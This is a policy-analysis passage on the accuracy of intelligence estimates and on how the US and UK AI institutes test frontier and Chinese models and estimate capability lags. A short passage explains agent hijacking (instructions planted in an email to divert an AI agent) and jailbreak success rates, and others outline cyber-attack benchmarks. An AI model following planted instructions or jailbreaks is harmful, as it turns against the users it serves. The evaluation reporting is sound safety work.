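Directive 203 binds only American agencies, so the Canadian record cannot show whether it works. American agencies had also improved before the directive existed. Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, found that their assessments of which countries wanted nuclear weapons went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s. He attributes the improvement to learning from early failures.

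### American reports and officials' hunches

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports with those of an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff use points to bet on events and the price serves as a joint forecast. The reports dated from 2012 to 2014, when the standards were in force. They expressed probability in words, so five experienced analysts read them and inferred percentages. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the outcome than the analysts' percentages. *Too soon to tell*, a published reply, objected that the analysts' inferences closely followed their own opinions, so the experiment may not have measured what the reports meant.

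Officials' first impressions are much less accurate than the Canadian forecasts. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman surveyed nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time.

The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever possibility a question raised. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should have added up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. Friedman thinks this tendency may contribute to threat inflation. In 2002, for example, analysts who asked only whether Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges would have found it easier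 to say yes than if they had also considered whether the tubes were for rockets.

Friedman's officials gave quick answers to a survey, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and colleagues. But the ministers and generals who read estimates may be more like Friedman's officials, and if so, they could turn a cautious estimate into a confident belief. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to every question.

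### Do structured techniques help?

After 2004, American agencies taught their analysts "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to counter bias. The CIA officer Richards Heuer devised one of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst makes a table of hypotheses and evidence and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. A hypothesis with four strongly supporting pieces of evidence and one strongly contrary piece therefore ranks below one with hardly any support and one mildly contrary piece.

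Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to use this technique or to work as they liked. Each had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to, given the tribes' relative sizes and twelve clues. The analysts who worked as they liked were slightly more accurate. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities to be consistent with one another and then averaging them across analysts helped far more, reducing the error by 61 percent. Most of the participants were new to the job, and real intelligence questions don't come with exact probabilities, but other experiments have also found little or no overall benefit from the technique.

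Heuer saw no need for such experiments. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) report in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that he asked in 2010 whether common sense wasn't enough to show that his method helped. They also worry that constant warnings against overconfidence push analysts into underconfidence, which makes their reports less useful.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* is more favourable. In a small sample of intelligence publications, the few that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. Considering more outcomes could help prevent surprises, but it is not evidence that the estimates were accurate.

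Research on compliance with Directive 203 has a similar gap. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade 64 reports against the standards, but left open whether reports with better grades also contain more accurate forecasts.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In November 2007 the American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Two years earlier they had judged, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They published the new key judgments in December, with an explanation of the terms they used for likelihood and confidence.

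Critics accused the drafters of overcorrecting for Iraq, or of trying to prevent a war. Their best evidence was a footnote defining "nuclear weapons program" as designing a weapon and secretly enriching uranium. The definition excluded the enrichment that Iran was carrying out openly, although producing the material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. The agencies also judged that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a weapon, but the finding that Iran had halted its weapons program came first and got most of the attention. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that he would have presented the findings differently.

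The judgment about the halt has held up well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that only scattered activities took place after that. The critics were right about the emphasis, since the drafters led with the reassuring finding and put an important qualification in a footnote. But this does not show that the drafters wanted to prevent a war.

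### Kabul, Kyiv and Gaza

In April 2021 the agencies wrote publicly that the Afghan government would struggle to hold off the Taliban if foreign forces withdrew their support. In July President Joe Biden said it was "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would take over the whole country. By the second week of August, officials were telling reporters that Kabul might fall within 90 days, but it fell on 15 August. The agencies foresaw the danger but badly misjudged how quickly the government would collapse, which mattered most to the people planning the evacuation.

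The agencies did much better at predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They warned allies months in advance and released some of their intelligence to the public. French analysts were sceptical. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, later explained that they had thought Russia's losses in conquering Ukraine would be too great. They were right that the losses would be heavy but wrong to conclude that Russia would not try, a mistake similar to the one analysts made about Cuba in 1962.

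American officials then expected Kyiv to fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), admitted in March 2022 that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. Seven months earlier, the agencies had overestimated the Afghan army's will to fight. They may have overcorrected, but two cases are too few to show that. Willingness to fight is much harder to observe than troops and tanks.

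On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a similar assault more than a year earlier, but officers thought Hamas couldn't carry it out. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the warning. The Israeli army's inquiry later blamed a belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence had created a devil's advocate unit to challenge the consensus, but this did not prevent a second surprise.

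### Pressure on analysts since 2025

In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee, who relayed the request as a White House official, writes that its wording closely matched the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the administration wanted to use for deportations. The council concluded that the government was not directing the gang, although the FBI thought some Venezuelan officials had helped the gang's members migrate. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pressed the council's acting chairman to "rethink" the assessment. He refused, and in May Gabbard dismissed him and his deputy.

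Gabbard's office said it was ending politicization. The pressure did not change the council's conclusion, but its leaders lost their jobs, which gives other analysts a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

In March 2025 Gabbard told senators that the agencies still thought Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June, shortly before American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, President Trump said she was wrong. Gabbard replied that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it chose to. Both her statements could be true, because the first was about Iran's intentions and the second about its capability.

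Trump said that the bombing had "obliterated" the sites, but the DIA estimated early on, with low confidence, that it had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that rebuilding would take years. The administration had good reason to treat a low-confidence report as provisional, but it dismissed the DIA's director that August, and Curlee attributes the dismissal to the agency's damage assessments.

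The administration argues that it is restoring objectivity, and it has some evidence of earlier faults. CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) examined the assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. It found that the drafting was rushed and that the senior intelligence officer for Russia received the final draft only hours before publication. Curlee accepts that there were problems, including the use of an unverified dossier over senior analysts' objections, but points out that the bipartisan Senate intelligence committee had endorsed the assessment.

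In February 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 older reports. According to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026), the president's advisory board had picked them from hundreds written over ten years, and an internal CIA review agreed that they fell short of the agency's standards. The reports the CIA released dealt with gay and transgender people in the Middle East, contraception during the pandemic, and women in white extremist groups. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026), Stabile defends the analysis in the last of these. A random sample graded by people who did not know which reports the administration disliked would have been a fairer test.

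In July 2026 the White House published raw intelligence in support of Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The agencies had jointly assessed that China did not try to affect the result. Curlee points out that one of the documents, a three-page CIA note, had no date, named no office or sources, and used none of the usual terms for uncertainty.

The text of Directive 203 has hardly changed, but the office that enforces it has. O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, argued in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that the choice of Bill Pulte as acting director in June suggested a more political role for the office. In November, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported that intelligence sharing with Congress and between departments had slowed and at times stopped, citing eight current and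 former officials and people briefed on the matter. If agencies can't see one another's intelligence, they are less able to dissent and spot errors. Curlee wants Congress to write the standards into law, require written reasons for withdrawing a report, and give the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general.

### AI in the 2026 threat assessment

The Director of National Intelligence publishes an annual survey of threats. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the March 2026 edition gives AI far more prominence than the previous two. The survey calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor to the United States. It reports that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to help choose targets and speed up decisions, and warns about the risks of autonomous weapons. The article's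 headline is stronger than its text, which explains that the assessment treats AI mainly as something that affects other threats, such as those from China and Russia.

None of the passages on AI that Defense One quotes from the 2026 assessment gives a likelihood or a level of confidence. Some don't need one, because they describe what has already happened. But the agencies wrote that other powers' progress in AI was challenging America's economic and security advantages, and a reader can't tell how large they thought the challenge was or how good their evidence was. They were a little clearer in the 2024 edition, where they judged that governments were "likely" to use generative AI and other intrusive technologies to repress people abroad over the next several years.

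Defense One criticizes the 2026 assessment for barely mentioning AI's use in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. The omission suited the policy of the Trump administration, which had since closed or cut back government efforts against disinformation. This is a reason to suspect politicization, but it does not prove it.

Two writers from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, complained that the assessment understated cyber threats in general. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* replied that a public summary should set out the agencies' priorities, not be as alarming as possible, and that exaggerating one threat could draw money and attention away from others. This is a fair defence of the assessment's tone. However, parts of what the assessment says about AI are arguably too strong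 as well as too mild, since nobody will be able to check for decades whether AI was the defining technology of the century.

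## AI institutes move from safety to security, 2023–2026

Britain and the United States founded their AI institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit that Britain hosted. Neither institute can make a company cooperate or stop it from releasing a model. Both governments have since redefined the work around national security, and in June 2026 the United States gave an intelligence agency a leading part in it.

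### Two new names

The US AI Safety Institute began inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, its first budget was $10 million and its consortium had more than 280 organisations. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other leading companies or provide for publishing test results. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, but the institute survived.

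Britain was the first to rename its institute, changing the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The renamed institute would focus on harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its remit explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that AI running an electricity grid could cause a disaster without anyone misusing it. The objection is serious because an agency that looks only for attackers will miss accidents. UK AISI did not drop the subject, however, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

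UK AISI also has close links to British intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The article argues that these connections help give the institute more influence in government than its American counterpart has.

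In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), it would serve as industry's main point of contact in the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people expected it to shift from safety to accelerating AI, but it kept testing models. In May 2026 CAISI expanded its testing agreements with companies, and the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

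### Industry's contact and its rivals' examiner

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, lists the centre's duties. The centre helps companies develop voluntary standards and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". It also leads unclassified tests of the same companies' models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its partners include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

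The centre must also assess adversaries' AI systems, how widely people are adopting foreign ones, and the state of international competition. It compares the capabilities of American and foreign systems, but it is instructed to look for backdoors and malign foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went further and told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

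An agency that serves American companies and promotes American standards has an interest in what it finds about their Chinese competitors. As with the air forces in 1960, it is harder to tell which findings would serve that interest, because evidence that Chinese models are weak or unsafe would help American companies sell their own, while evidence that China is catching up would help them argue against regulation at home.

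### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text. It sets up a process for new models:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
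2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
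5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. The agencies had until 1 August to set this up. CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September.

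The order covers only cyber capabilities, not the biological and chemical weapons risks that CAISI also tests for. It doesn't mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service notes that the process could miss dangerous models if companies decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. The order also provides no new money.

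Three days later, a presidential memorandum made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for prioritising the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI, including adversaries' models. CAISI was already assessing those models, so the two bodies could in principle check each other's conclusions.

### One body that sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order is less clear, because it gives the director "such a determination", which might mean only the choice of threshold. But Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* also takes the phrase to cover decisions about individual models. If both are right, a badly set threshold could make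 harmless models look dangerous or let dangerous ones through, and few people would be able to tell.

There is a good case for using classified expertise. The NSA has some of the government's best cyber specialists, and its director commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. Its staff can therefore judge better than most civilian testers whether a model's success in an exercise would matter in a real attack. Secrecy also makes a test harder to game, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. And publishing some of the hardest questions might give attackers ideas.

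OpenAI and others would still prefer a civilian agency to run the tests. The NSA's partners are not well placed to challenge it, because the Treasury is new to AI and CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year.

Outside experts can review secret work without making it public. Britain's Butler Review thought that MI6 could have shown its secret report on Iraqi chemical weapons to the government's own experts. The Federation of American Scientists similarly proposes that research centres already doing secret work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards for AI evaluations, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Energy Department's national laboratories also have classified facilities and would be more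 independent of the NSA. In 2001 the Energy Department, which was outside the CIA's control, identified the likely purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

### What outsiders can still read

By 9 June 2026, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government.

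At least two assessments appeared anyway, both of Chinese models. One covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. The other was a joint report with UK AISI in July on the cyber capabilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In a letter published in August by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna complained that recent assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

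The choice of models may have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download these two, so a report on them reveals nothing an American company shared in confidence. But if the government publishes mainly on Chinese models, readers will learn much more about the weaknesses of foreign systems than about those of American ones.

The halt drew criticism from both parties. Republican senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

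Americans can still learn something about American models from British tests. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the documents leave out, but outsiders have little else to judge it by. The companies also decide which British findings to include.

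### Four months, two directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. An official told Mitchell (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Transformer reports that the White House intervened, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and then an executive at MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

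CAISI has respected technical staff, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on aligning OpenAI's models. But Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models and delayed OpenAI's, and even good tests make little difference if officials don't use them in such decisions.

The centre receives $10 million a year, the same as its first budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says this is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and says Britain spends almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80–90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. A bill that the House Science Committee considered in June would write CAISI's role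 into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

### Closer to the White House

By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Intelligence director Jay Clayton, in his new AI role, leads a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026) writes in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

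The White House also planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, adds that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross therefore already had a role in running CAISI when he helped stop it from publishing.

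In November, two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News. The centre still had no permanent director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, and more influence would make any pressure on its findings more harmful.

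### How the institutes compare with intelligence agencies

The table compares a National Intelligence Estimate with the American government's tests of AI models.

| | Intelligence estimate | AI model tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence? | Intelligence agencies, often from secret sources | Developers, who volunteer unreleased models; anyone can download many Chinese ones |
| Who reads the result? | The president, senior policymakers and two congressional committees | Officials, and developers and researchers where the government chooses to share it |
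| Who may dissent? | Any agency, in the text or a footnote | The order gives nobody a way to record a dissent |
| Who can check? | Congressional committees, and historians once the archives open | People with access to the classified benchmark; outsiders can test only models they can use |

Unlike intelligence analysts in Washington, who could not test Soviet missiles, AI testers can run a model as often as they like. This is a great advantage, but for unreleased models the testers depend on companies that have an interest in the result and can refuse access.

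Policymakers are supposed to stay out of the analysis behind an intelligence estimate. CAISI's staff, however, now answer informally to a White House that makes AI policy and wants American companies to lead the market. UK AISI is also close to its government, but it can still publish and has far more staff.

The NSA's director must consult several other officials but doesn't have to record their objections. If CISA's director thought the threshold for a covered model was wrong, the order would not require anyone to tell Congress. In 2002, by contrast, the State Department's intelligence bureau could put its doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme in the estimate, where senators could read them.

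Outside researchers can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and repeat the government's tests if the government describes them in enough detail. They can't repeat tests of an American model before its release, or reproduce any result that depends on the classified benchmark.

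## Government estimates of how far Chinese AI lags, 2025–2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a series of tests of Chinese AI models and used some of them to estimate a capability lag, the number of months by which one group of models trails another on a chosen set of tests. These estimates are the closest equivalent in AI to counts of Soviet missiles. The testers have much better evidence than the CIA had in 1957, because they can download and run most of the Chinese models. But satellites eventually showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas no later count can settle a capability lag, because it depends on which tests are used.

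### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In its first comparison, released on 30 September 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It found the best American model ahead on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where that model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model.

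The security findings were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals, the same model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

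According to MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". "Dominates" was fair for cyber tasks but not for everything CAISI tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66 and 74 percent on two cyber benchmarks, while DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 37 and 40 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-5 scored 90 percent and V3.1 scored 89 percent.

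Lutnick also said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results justified a warning to businesses, but a low score in software engineering doesn't make a model dangerous. In an August letter, senators had asked him to look for backdoors in Chinese models (Office of Senator Young, 2025), but none of the key findings that CAISI listed in September was a backdoor.

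In November CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It called the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics. Both models scored 40 percent on one cyber benchmark, but on the other Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 37 percent, which seems more than a modest improvement. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English. It did not estimate a lag in months.

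### How CAISI turns scores into months

The first lag in months came with DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI adapted a method from exam scoring called item response theory, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

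p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where p is the probability of success, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. The method therefore assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage in odds over a weaker one on every task.

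CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

If V4 had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about 93 percent. If V4 had 10 percent, GPT-5.5 would have about 58. (In later reports CAISI describes 400 points as a tenfold increase, which gives a factor of about 14. The tripling is a rounded figure.)

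CAISI converts the gap from points to months by plotting the scores of each country's frontier models against their release dates, fitting a straight line for each country, and measuring how many months apart the lines are. It counts a model as frontier only if it beats every earlier model from the same country. A simpler comparison gives the same answer, since V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

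The American frontier had risen by about 460 points in those roughly eight months, or about 55 points a month. At that pace, a different set of tests that raised V4's score by 100 points would shorten the estimated lag by nearly two months.

### How the choice of tests moves the lag

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 roughly matched GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old. But according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the company's own paper described the model as "3 to 6 months behind" the best ones.

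CAISI's results show where the other months came from.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
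| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | Three competition sets | 96–100% | 96–97% |

CAISI gave the five domains equal weight and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Abstract reasoning had only one benchmark, so it counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. On a simple reading of these rules, the three benchmarks with the widest gaps carried half the total weight. Both models got nearly everything right on the mathematics benchmarks, so those could hardly show a gap.

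In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on openly available models, Brand and Lambert (2026) objected to all three benchmarks. CAISI had run V4 on only part of the cyber benchmark and extrapolated the rest. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is private. CAISI had also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

Brand and Lambert also thought CAISI's elicitation was weak because it gave models a simple set-up with a fixed budget, not the coding tools that developers train them to use. This is a good reason to think that CAISI underestimated what the models could do, but it applies to American models as well, so it doesn't show that CAISI overestimated the lag. Brand thinks that Chinese and other open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

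CAISI defended its choice of benchmarks in the original report, saying it had committed to them in advance rather than choosing them by their results. This rules out the most obvious kind of cherry-picking, but the set could still have favoured American models from the start. Private tests are harder to game, and V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software benchmark but by 34 on PortBench, the private one. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public test, or PortBench may be harder, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the tasks. The use of private tests cannot explain the whole lag, however, because the cyber benchmark is public.

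There is also some evidence that CAISI was not just looking for findings unfavourable to DeepSeek. It checked its set-up by reproducing one of the company's published results, and it found V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, by contrast, it had found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best.

### Britain's four to seven months

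In July 2026 both institutes published results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on cyber tasks with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The July assessment lists no test of abstract reasoning, one of the areas where V4 had done badly, so the drop in the overall lag from eight months in May to six in July is not a reliable measure of how much China had caught up.

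UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The two leading open models it tested were Chinese. It measured the gap by finding a closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases, rather than by using trend lines.

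UK AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It based this on 70 short tasks and a longer simulated attack. On the short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4 did about as well as one released five months before it. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

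That range leaves out V4's worst result. In the simulated attack, V4 did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out, so V4 was more than seven months behind on that test. UK AISI was less confident in the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. It also said it had probably slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their full capabilities. The six-to-ten-month figure came from internal tests, so outsiders have little way to check how much the gap narrowed.

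UK AISI measures the gap mainly because the gap gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills. Defenders therefore need to know how long open models will take to match today's closed models, but UK AISI's figure measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open ones have now. The wait could be longer than that figure. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had recorded, and the institute warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

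### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model's performance with the eight-month lag CAISI had found for DeepSeek. The article's evidence came mainly from Arena, a popular ranking site where Kimi K3 came first for building web pages.

A week after the launch, the two institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In ExploitBench, one of the two tests they used, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches across 41 flaws, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to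 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models reached the most serious milestone on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is the simulated attack that UK AISI had used on GLM-5.2 and V4. The target is an imitation company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one because nobody is defending it, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its designers built in a route to the end. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

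The institutes correctly concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the most recent frontier models on cyber, but the gap would have looked smaller beside slightly older models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported ExploitBench scores of 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 41 percent for GPT-5.5, both released less than three months before Kimi K3. The scores in the two reports aren't exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21 percent in one and 24 percent in the other. Even so, Kimi K3 seems to have been far behind the American models of the summer and much closer to those of the spring.

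The report gave no lag in months. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. A week is already a short time to test a model, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That deadline would give testers less time for elicitation and make underestimates more likely.

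The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's training data explains why it was weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the output of one of Anthropic's. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so its model would have supplied few hacking examples to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a lag measured on programming would be a poor guide to the lag in cyberattacks.

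### Independent estimates

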